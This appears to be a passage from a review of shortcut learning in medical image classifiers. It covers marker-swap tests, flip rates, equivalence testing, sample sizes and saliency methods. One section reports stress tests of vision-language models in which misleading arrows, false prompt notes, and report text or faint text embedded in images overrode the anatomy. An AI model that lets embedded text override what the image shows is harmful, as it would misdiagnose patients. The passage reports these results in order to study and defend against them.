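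The researchers edited the images by hand, which limited how many they could test, and DeGrave says editing the whole dataset this way was infeasible. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models and classified thousands of radiographs, but the published marker swaps cover far fewer images. The researchers did not recompute the AUC after swapping markers throughout a test set. The swaps therefore show that the classifiers relied on markers, but not how much of the fall in AUC from 0.992 to 0.76 was due to them.

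DeGrave and colleagues also trained new networks on radiographs cropped to their central 75%, which removed the markers at the edges. If markers had caused much of the original networks' drop in performance on outside data, the new networks should have done better there, but they did not do significantly better (p = 0.46 for Dataset I and 0.60 for Dataset II). The researchers think the new networks switched to other shortcuts, such as the size of the lungs relative to the image or the overall brightness. That fits the swap results, but so does the possibility that the original networks used markers along with so many other cues that markers contributed little to the drop. With only five networks per condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

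### Shoulders, and shortcuts that work elsewhere

The shoulder test shows that the classifier also responded to cues other than lettering. For the first image, the study reports a shift of +6.57, although the outputs printed beside it differ by 6.47. Either way, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose more than 600-fold. The p-value of 5.00 × 10⁻³ again means that 4 of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. In the second image, the predicted odds rose about 230-fold, and 6 random patches had a larger effect.

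For the first image, the researchers pasted the random patches in the same top corners as the shoulders. This controlled for any change in score caused by covering a marker, which those corners often contain. When they repeated the shoulder test on 20 images, they put the random patches in random positions. The shoulders again had a larger effect than the average patch in every image, but this control did not account for the effect of covering the corners.

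Some of these shortcuts would also work at another hospital. In both datasets, women made up a smaller share of the COVID-19 images than of the others. They accounted for 35.8% of the GitHub-COVID images compared with 43.5% of the NIH ones, and 43.2% of the BIMCV-COVID-19+ images compared with 50.9% of the PadChest ones. A classifier that recognised a patient's sex could therefore gain a little accuracy on either dataset without detecting disease. Networks can recognise sex easily. When the researchers trained networks to predict sex or projection, the AUC was at least 0.949 for both, even on the dataset the networks had not seen.

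The link between projection and COVID-19 reversed between the two datasets. Front-to-back images were less common among the GitHub-COVID images than among the NIH ones (26% against 40%), but far more common in BIMCV-COVID-19+ than in PadChest (58.1% against 4.7%). A classifier that learned the link in one dataset would therefore be misled in the other. What a classifier learned about the markers did not transfer either, because their appearance differed between the collections.

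DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that a good result at an outside hospital does not show that a classifier relies on signs of disease. Shortcuts that happened to work in both datasets probably contributed even to the AUC of 0.76. Some markers, such as the word "PORTABLE", could also work as shortcuts in both datasets, so testing at another hospital cannot replace a marker test.

The researchers also trained networks on Dataset III, which kept the positive images from Dataset II but took its 3,086 negative images from the same hospitals and period as the positive ones. These networks reached an AUC of 0.80 on Dataset I, against 0.70 for those trained on Dataset II, even though Dataset III had only about a twentieth as many images. Heatmaps shifted towards the lungs in 19 of 21 radiographs. The thesis reports no marker swap for these networks, so it remains unclear how much they still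 relied on markers.

### Arrows and written text on newer models

More recent studies have examined foundation models, which are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks, and vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. Several come close to a marker test, but none of those described here swaps one hospital's markers for another's.

*RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds signs of disease to radiographs that have no findings, and measures how far the scores of existing classifiers rise. Unlike a marker test, this checks whether a classifier responds to disease, but a classifier that does can also respond to markers.

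*Dyslexify* (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values, to look for encoded text in WhyXrayCLIP, a model for chest radiographs, and in a similar model for skin lesions. The paper suggests that "R" markers in the X-ray training images may have affected the results, but its heading and caption contradict each other about which model encoded text more strongly. The probes also don't show whether either model relies on text, because a network can encode text without using it.

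In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) drew arrows on chest radiographs, in the style of annotations radiologists add in hospital viewing software, and measured the effect on model answers. GitHub-COVID also contained arrows, left over from the publications its images came from, and heatmaps of the COVID-19 classifiers had highlighted them. Those classifiers used arrows as a sign of which collection an image came from. A vision-language model may also treat an arrow as an instruction to look at a particular spot.

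A radiologist confirmed the correct finding for each of 240 radiographs and chose a plausible wrong one. Ten vision-language models then picked an answer from 12 options for each image without an arrow. For a subset of the images, they answered again with an arrow on the correct finding or one meant to suggest the wrong finding. Among images that a model had first answered correctly, a misleading arrow made the answer wrong in 61.7% of cases, averaged across the models, and an arrow on the correct finding did so in 42.4%.

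The second number is a rough control, and it suggests that much of the effect comes from adding any arrow at all. Without an arrow, the models got only 8.3% to 35.8% of answers right, and guessing among the 12 options would give 8.3%. Many of the initially correct answers must therefore have been lucky, and any change to the image is likely to turn a lucky answer into a wrong one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not exclude such cases. Adding an arrow of the same size in an empty corner would show how much a meaningless symbol changes the answers.

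Only 16.5% of the new answers matched the diagnosis the arrow was meant to suggest, compared with the 9% expected if models chose at random among the 11 wrong options. This suggests that the arrows did not work mainly by pointing models to a particular diagnosis. Misleading text had a much more specific effect. When Lee and colleagues put a false preliminary note in the prompt, 78.1% of correct answers became wrong, and 85.3% of those wrong answers matched the note. They did not check whether the models could tell which finding an arrow was supposed to suggest, so the arrows may have been too vague.

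Accuracy over all the images in each condition avoids the problem of selecting lucky answers:

| Model | No arrow | Arrow on the finding | Misleading arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 28.8% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 27.0% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 20.9% | 10.6% |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 35.8% | 21.5% | 32.2% |

The columns cover different images. The published percentages and totals imply 163 radiographs with an arrow on the finding and 199 with a misleading arrow. The first group contains no normal radiographs, since they have no finding to point at, and the extra 36 in the second group are presumably normal. If the other 163 are the same in both groups, the extra 36 alone cannot explain GPT-5.5's low score of 13.6% in the last column. The model answered 47 of the 163 correctly when the arrow was on the finding. If moving the arrow had no effect, it would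 have scored at least 23.6% (47 of 199), even with all 36 extra images wrong. The arrow's position therefore seems to affect this model's answers.

NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a model built for chest X-rays, shows the opposite pattern and was more accurate when the arrow was misleading. The correct arrows may have confused it, but a model that ignored arrows and often answered "no finding" would also do better on the group with normal radiographs. Consistent with this second explanation, none of the answers that a misleading arrow turned wrong matched the finding the arrow was meant to suggest. The average across ten models may therefore combine quite different kinds of behaviour.

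Written text can have a much stronger effect than an arrow. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten vision-language models whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. On clean images, the models correctly called a median of 59% of the tumour-free studies tumour-free (a specificity of 0.59). When the researchers put a radiology report on the images, all ten models reported a tumour in every tumour-free study, a specificity of 0.

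The result shows that text within an image can override the anatomy, so a marker test on a vision-language model should include words with a medical meaning, such as "PORTABLE" or "ICU", as well as plain letters. It does not show that the models would use a hospital token, because a report that states a diagnosis is very different from an "R" in the corner of a chest radiograph. The models could read the diagnosis, so they did not need to learn in training that the text went with tumours.

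Akbasli and colleagues also tried text too faint for human reviewers to notice. The median false-positive rate, the share of tumour-free studies that a model called positive, was 0.84. Instructions meant to protect the models from such text lowered the median to 0.67, but three models still reported a tumour in every tumour-free study.

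## How should a shift in predictions be measured and judged?

When DeGrave and colleagues swapped one pair of markers, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, yet neither image changed class. Whether this effect is large depends on the measure. A tester can report the change in probability, the change in log odds, the flip rate, or the change in AUC on an edited test set, and these measures can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier. The tester also has to decide how large a shift is too large and how many images are needed to rule out a shift of that size.

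### One shift on several scales

If inserting a marker adds 2 to the log odds of pneumonia in every image, it multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, whatever the original score.

| Probability before | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability after | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −3.89 | −1.89 | 0.13 | +0.11 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.61 | 0.65 | +0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
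| 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.94 | 0.99 | +0.04 |

The change in probability is easy to explain to a clinician. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses a measure of this kind, comparing a classifier's confidence on a chest radiograph with its confidence on a copy in which the suspected shortcut has been edited. But the same marker effect on the log-odds can look about ten times smaller when the original probability is 0.95 than when it is 0.20. If most of a classifier's scores lie near 0 or 1, it will seem insensitive to markers even when it is not.

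Log odds avoid this problem, but they can make a trivial change look important. A shift of +2 also takes a probability from one in a million to one in 135,000, and no clinician would treat those two patients differently.

The flip rate counts only changes that cross the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a shift of +2 in log-odds flips only the images that began between 0.12 and 0.50. At a threshold of 0.1, it flips those that began between 0.015 and 0.10, so an image at 0.02 changes class and one at 0.20 does not. The flip rate therefore depends on how many images lie just below the threshold, as well as on the marker.

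A threshold of 0.5 is often the wrong choice. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, compared six public classifiers for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.101 to 0.757 across the classifiers. They gave each classifier its own threshold, because at a shared 0.5 the flip rates would partly have reflected differences in how the classifiers scale their scores. In a marker test, the natural choice is the hospital's own threshold.

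Percentiles are another way to compare classifiers that scale their scores differently. *RoentMod* reports how far an edit moves an image's percentile. An image that rises from the 40th to the 90th percentile has passed half of the comparison images, whatever the scores are. But when many images have nearly the same score, a tiny change in score can raise an image by many percentiles.

### Change in AUC on edited images

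If a marker adds 2 to every image's log odds, inserting it into every test image preserves the ranking and therefore the AUC. The AUC changes only if the edit changes some images' scores relative to others'.

Suppose the classifier's log odds follow two bell curves, one for images with pneumonia and one for images without it, each with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the AUC is 0.90. Inserting the marker only into the images without pneumonia moves the curves 2 closer together and lowers the AUC to 0.63. Even with the same classifier and marker, the change in AUC depends on which images receive the marker, so it means little unless the tester also reports which ones did.

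Xing and colleagues measured both flip rate and AUC, although they edited each radiograph's projection rather than a marker. They trained classifiers on ten datasets in which projection predicted effusion more and more strongly, then used an image generator to give every test radiograph the opposite projection. The flip rate rose from 11% for the weakest link to 47% for the strongest, while the AUC on unedited images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. The test images had the same link between projection and effusion as the training images, so a classifier that used projection still ranked them fairly well.

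As a control, the researchers mirrored the images, moved them slightly, and changed their brightness and contrast. The flip rate from these edits stayed roughly flat across the ten levels. The control images did not pass through the image generator, so they don't show how many flips the generator's flaws caused. But those flaws should have been similar at every level, so they are unlikely to explain the rise.

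A second experiment with three of the training sets included the AUC on edited images:

| Link between projection and effusion | AUC, original images | AUC, edited images | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.841 | 0.748 | 7.0% |
| Intermediate | 0.816 | 0.663 | 25.3% |
| Strongest | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59.3% |

The AUC fell by 0.09 even in the first row, which Xing and colleagues treat as the unbiased case. Damage from the editing may explain part of the drop. But this training set was not balanced either. Effusion appeared in 9.9% of its front-to-back images and 17.9% of its back-to-front images, so the classifier could have learned a weak version of the shortcut.

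Between the second and third rows, the flip rate more than doubled, while the fall in AUC grew only from 0.15 to 0.17. Someone who looked only at the fall in AUC would conclude that the two classifiers relied on projection to about the same degree.

### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, defined a flip rate for planted shortcuts that counts flips in one direction. In one experiment, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto hand radiographs of children before puberty and trained networks to sort such radiographs into five stages of development. Their spurious score is

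S = P(f(x with tag) = c, given that f(x) ≠ c)

Here f(x) is the class the network predicts and c is the class that carried the tag in training. To estimate the score, a tester takes images without the tag that the network does not assign to c, adds the tag to each, and calculates the fraction that the network then assigns to c. If the network reassigns 60 of 400 such images to c, the score is 0.15. Images already assigned to c are left out because they cannot switch to c, so including them would lower the score.

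Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues: the tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for any cue, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. They wanted clear examples of both kinds to test explanation methods, and widely separated cut-offs suit that purpose.

The cut-offs are less useful for judging a classifier that a hospital wants to buy. A score of 0.4 falls into neither category, even though a marker changes the diagnosis in 40% of the eligible images. Classifiers trained on ordinary hospital data may well fall between the cut-offs, because real markers usually predict disease less reliably than planted ones do. A score below 0.1 does not show that a classifier is safe either, since at 0.09 the marker for a disease would turn 9 of every 100 negative results into positive ones.

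Like the flip rate, the spurious score does not count shifts that fail to cross the decision threshold. If a classifier gives every healthy patient a pneumonia probability of 0.01, a shift of +2 in log odds raises it to 0.07, and at a threshold of 0.5 the spurious score is zero. A low score is therefore more convincing when the shift in log odds is also small.

The score would be more useful for chest radiographs if testers calculated it in both directions and also reported it for a control edit, such as a scrambled letter. Both directions matter because a marker can also be associated with health. In the PadChest images, for example, those with an "R" in the corner had a low rate of collapsed lung, so the tester would start with images that the classifier flags and count how many become negative after the edit.

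### When opposite shifts cancel

Suppose a marker raises the log odds by 1.5 in half of the images and lowers them by 1.5 in the other half. The average shift is zero, even though the marker has multiplied or divided every image's predicted odds by about 4.5. An image that began with a predicted probability of 0.50 ends at either 0.82 or 0.18.

A swap between hospitals can easily produce shifts that cancel out, so the tester should report each direction of the swap separately. Shifts can also cancel out within one hospital if a marker's effect depends on something else in the image, such as the projection.

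One remedy is to average the sizes of the shifts, ignoring their signs, which gives 1.5 in the example above. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of language models and misinformation, reports such an average alongside the flip rate. In practice, however, this average never reaches zero. If editing alone causes random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average size is about 0.4 even when the classifier ignores the marker. The average can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the same average for control edits.

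Even this average can hide strong reliance in a small group of images. If the score shifts by 4 for 5% of the images and stays the same for the rest, the average shift is just 0.2. That 5% might all come from the intensive care unit. A histogram of the shifts, split by hospital, department and projection, would show such a group.

An empirical p-value, like the one DeGrave and colleagues used, measures how unusual a shift is compared with those from random edits, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

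### Why a non-significant shift is not evidence of no shift

Suppose a tester edits 20 images and finds an average shift of +0.30 in log odds, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.40 to +1.00. It includes zero, so the shift is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the marker has no effect, because the interval also includes +1.00, which would nearly triple the odds.

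Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a result can be non-significant because the effect is negligible or because the data are too few or too variable to reveal it. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that reducing the number of participants makes a non-significant result more likely without making the groups any more alike. Similarly, a developer who wanted to pass a marker test could test fewer images.

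An equivalence test assumes that the average shift is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The tester first chooses a margin, which is the largest average shift that would be too small to matter, say 0.5 in either direction. The usual procedure then uses two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true average is +0.5 or more and the other of the hypothesis that it is −0.5 or less. If both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the average shift lies within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the average shift lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5.

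| Images | Average shift | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within ±0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.30 | −0.40 to +1.00 | −0.28 to +0.88 | No | No |
| 500 | +0.30 | +0.17 to +0.43 | +0.19 to +0.41 | Yes | Yes |

With 20 images, the result is inconclusive. With 500, the marker has an effect, but the average effect is smaller than the margin. Distinguishing whether an effect exists from whether it is large enough to matter is essential in very large tests. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of language models with more than 11,000 paired trials, notes that at this size even an effect far too small to matter will be statistically significant.

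The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the data. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing it on the smallest effect of interest. A tester who looks at the first row of the table and then picks a margin of 0.9 could declare almost any result equivalent. The tester can still usefully report the smallest margin that the data would support, here 0.88, as long as they describe it correctly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible.

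An equivalence test on the average shift can also miss large shifts in opposite directions, because they cancel out. If half of 500 images shift by +1.5 and half by −1.5, the 90% interval for the average runs from about −0.11 to +0.11, and the classifier passes easily. The tester should apply the test separately to each direction of a swap and to each important group of patients, and should also set a limit on the flip rate.

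### How many images and training runs are enough

If the true average shift is zero and the standard deviation is again 1.5, a tester needs about 80 images for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within ±0.5. Halving the margin to ±0.25 roughly quadruples the number, to about 310.

Flips need a different calculation. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 for 100 images gives p = 0.0295, so a test with no flips in 100 images is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple version: after n operations without a particular complication, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n, if n is above 30.

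By the same rule, showing that the flip rate is at most 1% takes 300 images with no flips, and showing that it is at most 0.1% takes 3,000. If one image flips, the 1% limit requires about 475 images. DeGrave and colleagues repeated their marker swap on 20 images, too few to establish either limit. Even with no flips in 20 images, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects. If only 10 of the 100 images come from intensive care and none of them flip, the result is compatible with a flip rate as high as 26% in that subgroup. This figure comes from the full formula because 3/n is too rough for so few images.

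These numbers apply to independent images, and several radiographs of one patient are not independent. *ModaLens* (2026) measured how often vision-language models changed their answers when the researchers replaced one chest radiograph with another. In one subset of 396 trials, the answer changed in 51%, with a 95% interval of 41% to 58%. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole patients, which keeps each patient's trials together. Treating all 396 trials as independent would have given an interval of about 46% to 56%, which is too narrow. About 130 independent trials would give an interval as wide as the one reported.

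Testing more images can show how one trained classifier responds to markers, but not whether a training method reliably produces classifiers that ignore them. Training the same network again with a different random seed gives a different classifier. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, the flip rate for the strongest link averaged 59% across five networks, each trained on a different part of the data, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

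In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) worked out how many training runs such a claim needs. When each run has its own test sample, the variance of its measured AUC is σ² + v, where σ² comes from differences between runs and v from the limited number of test images. Testing more images reduces only v. If each source has a standard deviation of 0.01, the measured AUC has a standard deviation of 0.014, and unlimited test images would reduce it only to 0.010. Beyond that, estimating a method's average AUC more precisely requires training more networks.

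The motivating example compared two training methods with two runs each. Their average AUCs differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 came nowhere near showing that the methods were equivalent (p = 0.33). In simulations, the test showed equivalence only about 3% of the time with two runs per method. Each method would need 12 runs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the two were exactly equal. These figures are for AUC on a different task, so a marker test would need its own estimate of the variation between runs, but two or three runs are unlikely to be enough.

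### Tying the margin to clinical harm

*Replication of null results* describes choosing the margin as the main challenge of equivalence testing. The margin can be based on noise. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), which examines methods for making a network forget a class of images, set its margin at 5 percentage points because results varied by 3 to 4 points between training runs. The researchers also judged that a 5-point difference would not matter to an attacker. A marker test needs a similar judgement about what would matter to patients, since a shift can be smaller than the variation between runs and still cause missed diagnoses.

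Tomek and colleagues suggest asking for the smallest result that would change clinical practice. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest radiographs a year, of which 500 show pneumonia. Its clinicians decide that markers may cause at most 5 additional missed cases and 190 additional false alarms a year. The margins for the two kinds of flip are therefore 1% of the 500 images with pneumonia and 2% of the 9,500 without it. Even if no predictions flip, the tester needs 300 images with pneumonia and 150 without to meet these margins. Since one radiograph in 20 shows pneumonia, finding 300 could require about 6,000 consecutive radiographs.

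The calculation also depends on how often the marker appears. If only 100 of the 500 pneumonia images carry the word "PORTABLE", 5 missed cases are 5% of those images, and 60 test images would be enough. But all five missed patients would be from the group with the marker. These patients are likely to be the sickest, so the clinicians might want a stricter limit for them.

Some flips will correct a mistake, for example when a marker pushes the score for a missed pneumonia over the threshold. The tester should count these separately and not subtract them from the harmful flips, because the classifier detected those cases with the help of a marker and may miss similar ones at a hospital that marks its images differently.

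The tester can also use the original scores to convert a limit on flips into a margin in log odds. If the limit is 1% of the pneumonia images, and 1% of them score within 0.3 above the threshold, lowering every score by 0.3 would flip that 1% to negative, so the margin for a downward shift is 0.3. This works only if the marker shifts all the scores by about the same amount, and the margin has to be recalculated whenever the hospital changes its threshold.

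## How does a tester know which markers to try?

A marker test can reveal a classifier's reliance only on the markers that the tester edits. If a classifier relies on technologists' initials and the tester swaps only the L and the R, the scores may barely change. So the tester first needs a list of candidate markers, which can come from the images, from explanations of the classifier's output, or from the classifier's internal values.

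### Candidates from the images

The most direct method is to look through a few hundred radiographs from each source, especially their corners and borders. The tester notes the wording, style and position of every marker and counts how often each occurs with and without the disease. Software that finds text, like the tool Selby and colleagues built to erase it, could speed up the count. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a proposal for a living review, a regularly updated record of the shortcuts and other artifacts in each dataset, so that new testers would not have to repeat the whole search.

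A tester can find more markers to try by comparing a classifier's performance on images with and without a suspicious object. Pedersen and colleagues cite a network that detected collapsed lung with an AUC of 0.940 on images with a chest drain, a common treatment, and 0.770 on images without one. A tester can also split images by any marker, such as the word "PORTABLE". A gap doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the marker, because the disease may be easier to see in one of the groups.

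A third method is to average all the images from each source. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues did this for PadChest and the NIH collection in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), and the two averages differed in regions far from the lungs. Whether a marker shows up in an average depends on how much its position varies between images. Suppose a letter has a brightness of 255 and its background 20. If the letter covers a particular pixel in 60% of a hospital's images, the average there is 161. If technologists place it freely and it covers any one pixel in only 2% of images, the average is 25 and the letter is barely visible. Averaging therefore works well for finding text that software prints in a fixed position but tends to miss lead letters that people place by hand.

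Image-translation networks can find markers whose position varies between images. Such a network learns to make an image from one group, say hospital A, look like it came from another, say hospital B. The tester then compares each image with its translation. If the network keeps redrawing the R in B's style, the tester adds the R to the list. But a network trained only on the two sets of images shows how the hospitals differ, and a particular classifier may not use those differences. Counterfactual explanations address this by altering an image until the output of the classifier under test changes.

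### Candidates from saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap of how much each pixel influences a classifier's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter, not if a whole letter disappeared. Methods such as SHAP come closer to measuring the effect of removing a letter. SHAP divides the image into regions, hides them in many combinations and estimates how much each region contributes to the score. This amounts to many crude removal tests, so it can have the problems with covering parts of an image described earlier.

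There are too many maps to inspect one by one, so some methods sort them first. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reviews several, including SpRAy, which groups similar maps and looks for unusual clusters. SpRAy works best when a cue always appears in the same place, as many printed markers do. A person still has to check each cluster, because an unusual one may reflect a rare but valid sign of disease.

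Looking for unusual behaviour can also fail when a shortcut is too common. Pahde and colleagues planted a timestamp in images of the digestive tract and found that it did not clearly stand out when they grouped the network's internal units by behaviour. They suggest that a dominant cue can become part of the network's normal behaviour, in which case the tester should inspect the typical groups too. When they brightened chest radiographs of enlarged hearts, SpRAy detected the change easily, but it was hard to see in the groups of internal units.

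Once a reviewer has found a few examples of a cue, software can help find more. Pahde and colleagues computed the direction in which a network's internal values differ between images with and without the cue, then ranked the remaining images by how far they lie in that direction. In chest radiographs, this method found pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. The same direction can also locate the cue within an image. The researchers note that one could then cut the cue out and paste it onto other images to measure the classifier's response, which would be an insertion test.

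### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Researchers rarely know for certain what a classifier relies on, so it is hard to use real shortcuts to study whether explanations can expose a cue nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues therefore planted their own shortcuts. Besides the hand radiographs from the previous section, they used knee radiographs sorted by arthritis severity and photographs of dogs sorted by breed, and they planted the same tag, stripes or blur in one class of each. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on the cue and which were normal.

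They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. An ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. The ranges below cover four gradient-based methods on the hand radiographs.

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on images with the cue, against the ideal map | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
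| Reliant against normal network, images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Reliant against normal network, images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Normal network on images with the cue, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | not reported |

The first row shows that the maps were fairly good at pointing to a visible tag but poor at pointing to blur. The last row shows that even when a network did not rely on the tag, its maps resembled one that highlights only the tag, so a highlighted marker does not prove that the network relies on it. Guided backpropagation scored highest in both rows, with 0.81 in the first.

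The second row represents a tester who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this tester. But for three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps from the two kinds of network did differ. The similarity between maps from two separately trained normal networks is missing, and it might be just as low. The stronger reason to expect failure is that in practice the tester has no normal network to compare with, and a map of an image without the tag can't highlight it.

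Two other kinds of explanation also required the tester to suspect the right cue. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept for which the user supplies example images. It detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but had difficulty detecting the blur even then. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal that a network relied on a planted cue. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and it revealed the tag only when the researchers chose a test image that had one. A third method, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested.

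Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a classifier that sorted dogs by breed. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw either one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions, and half the groups received a warning about possible shortcuts. Because the task was sorting dogs, the results are weak evidence of how radiologists would perform.

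| Median rating of the classifier that relied on a shortcut | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (saliency maps) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations lowered the rating of the faulty classifier by about a point, but only participants who had been warned and saw concept scores tended to reject it. Those who saw influential training images without a warning also gave the normal classifier a median rating of 3, so their lower rating of the faulty one may reflect general caution.

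### A hospital tag in up to all positive images

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more hopeful conclusion using chest radiographs. They trained networks on CheXpert, Stanford's public collection, to detect an enlarged heart, and added one of three cues to the images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the bottom. The cue appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images and none of the negative ones. The test images had the same proportions, so the AUC rose with the percentage of positive images containing the cue and was almost 1 at 100%.

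The first of their two metrics, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that fall among the 10% of pixels the explanation ranks as most influential. A score of 1 means that these pixels include the whole cue, and random highlighting would score about 0.1. The metric does not penalise highlighting elsewhere, so if a tag takes up 1% of the image, an explanation can score 1 even though 90% of the pixels it highlights are outside the tag.

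The second metric is the correlation between an image's explanation with the cue and its explanation without it. If the cue changes the prediction, the explanation should change too, so a lower correlation is better. For both metrics, the researchers used only images whose predicted class flipped when they added or removed the cue, with up to 100 images per evaluation.

SHAP and Attri-Net performed best among the six methods. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag, probably because the tag was small enough to fit inside one of its regions, but it struggled with the bright lines. Attri-Net, which did better overall, is itself a classifier, designed to be interpretable. For each disease, it generates a map of the changes that would alter the diagnosis and bases its prediction on that map. It is therefore useful to a developer choosing a design, but a tester can't apply it to a hospital's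 existing classifier.

Guided backpropagation highlighted the cues about as much when the training data contained none as when it contained many. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, since an ideal explanation would ignore a cue that the classifier had no reason to learn. But even when the training data contained no cues, they scored only images in which the cue flipped the prediction. The cue affected the classifier's output in those images, perhaps because they were close to the decision threshold, so highlighting it was not necessarily wrong.

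Some results are missing at 100%, where the incentive to learn the cue was greatest, because no prediction flipped. As with DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap, the lack of flips does not show that the classifiers ignored the cue. Sun and colleagues don't report the changes in scores, which would have shown whether these classifiers hardly responded to the cue or responded strongly without any prediction changing class.

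### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found gradient-based maps unreliable, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or Attri-Net, which performed best in Sun and colleagues' study. The studies also measured different things. Sun and colleagues used images that contained a cue whose position they already knew, and measured whether an explanation covered it. That corresponds to the first row of Adebayo and colleagues' table, where gradient-based maps also did fairly well with the tag. Sun and colleagues did not test whether a person unaware of the cue would notice it, and they list experiments with people as future work.

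Saliency maps probably give a tester some help in finding hospital tokens. In Adebayo and colleagues' hardest case, the tester sees only images without the cue. This is unusual in practice, because a token that appears on most of a hospital's radiographs will also appear on most of the images the tester inspects. A good map could then draw attention to the token, but the tester would also see many maps that highlight a harmless marker.

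Part of the disagreement may also come from the metrics. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, created artificial saliency maps for a toy task with simple shapes. On Adebayo and colleagues' measure of agreement with the ideal map, pure noise scored 0.965, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps. The measure may behave better on radiographs, but the high score for noise shows why a similarity score needs a baseline.

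Cardozo and colleagues proposed training a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it relies on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 normal ones, and kept 30 of each for testing. When the cue was a small square, the second classifier identified the type of network from saliency maps with 100% accuracy on one of the two sets of toy images. It did so even for images that had no square and belonged to a class unrelated to it, although the researchers could see no obvious sign of reliance in those maps. So explanations can contain information that people can't see. However, the second classifier had learned from networks that relied on the same square, so the experiment does not show that it would recognise a new cue.

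### Does a clean saliency map mean a clean classifier?

Viviano and colleagues tested a related assumption, that a network that relies on the relevant part of an image will also do well on new data. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts, taking 90% of the training images with the condition from PadChest and 10% from the NIH collection, and reversed the proportions for testing. The average AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when both sources supplied equal shares. In a second task, they linked pneumonia to the projection of the image in the same way. They then tried several training methods meant to stop the networks from using anything outside the relevant part of the image.

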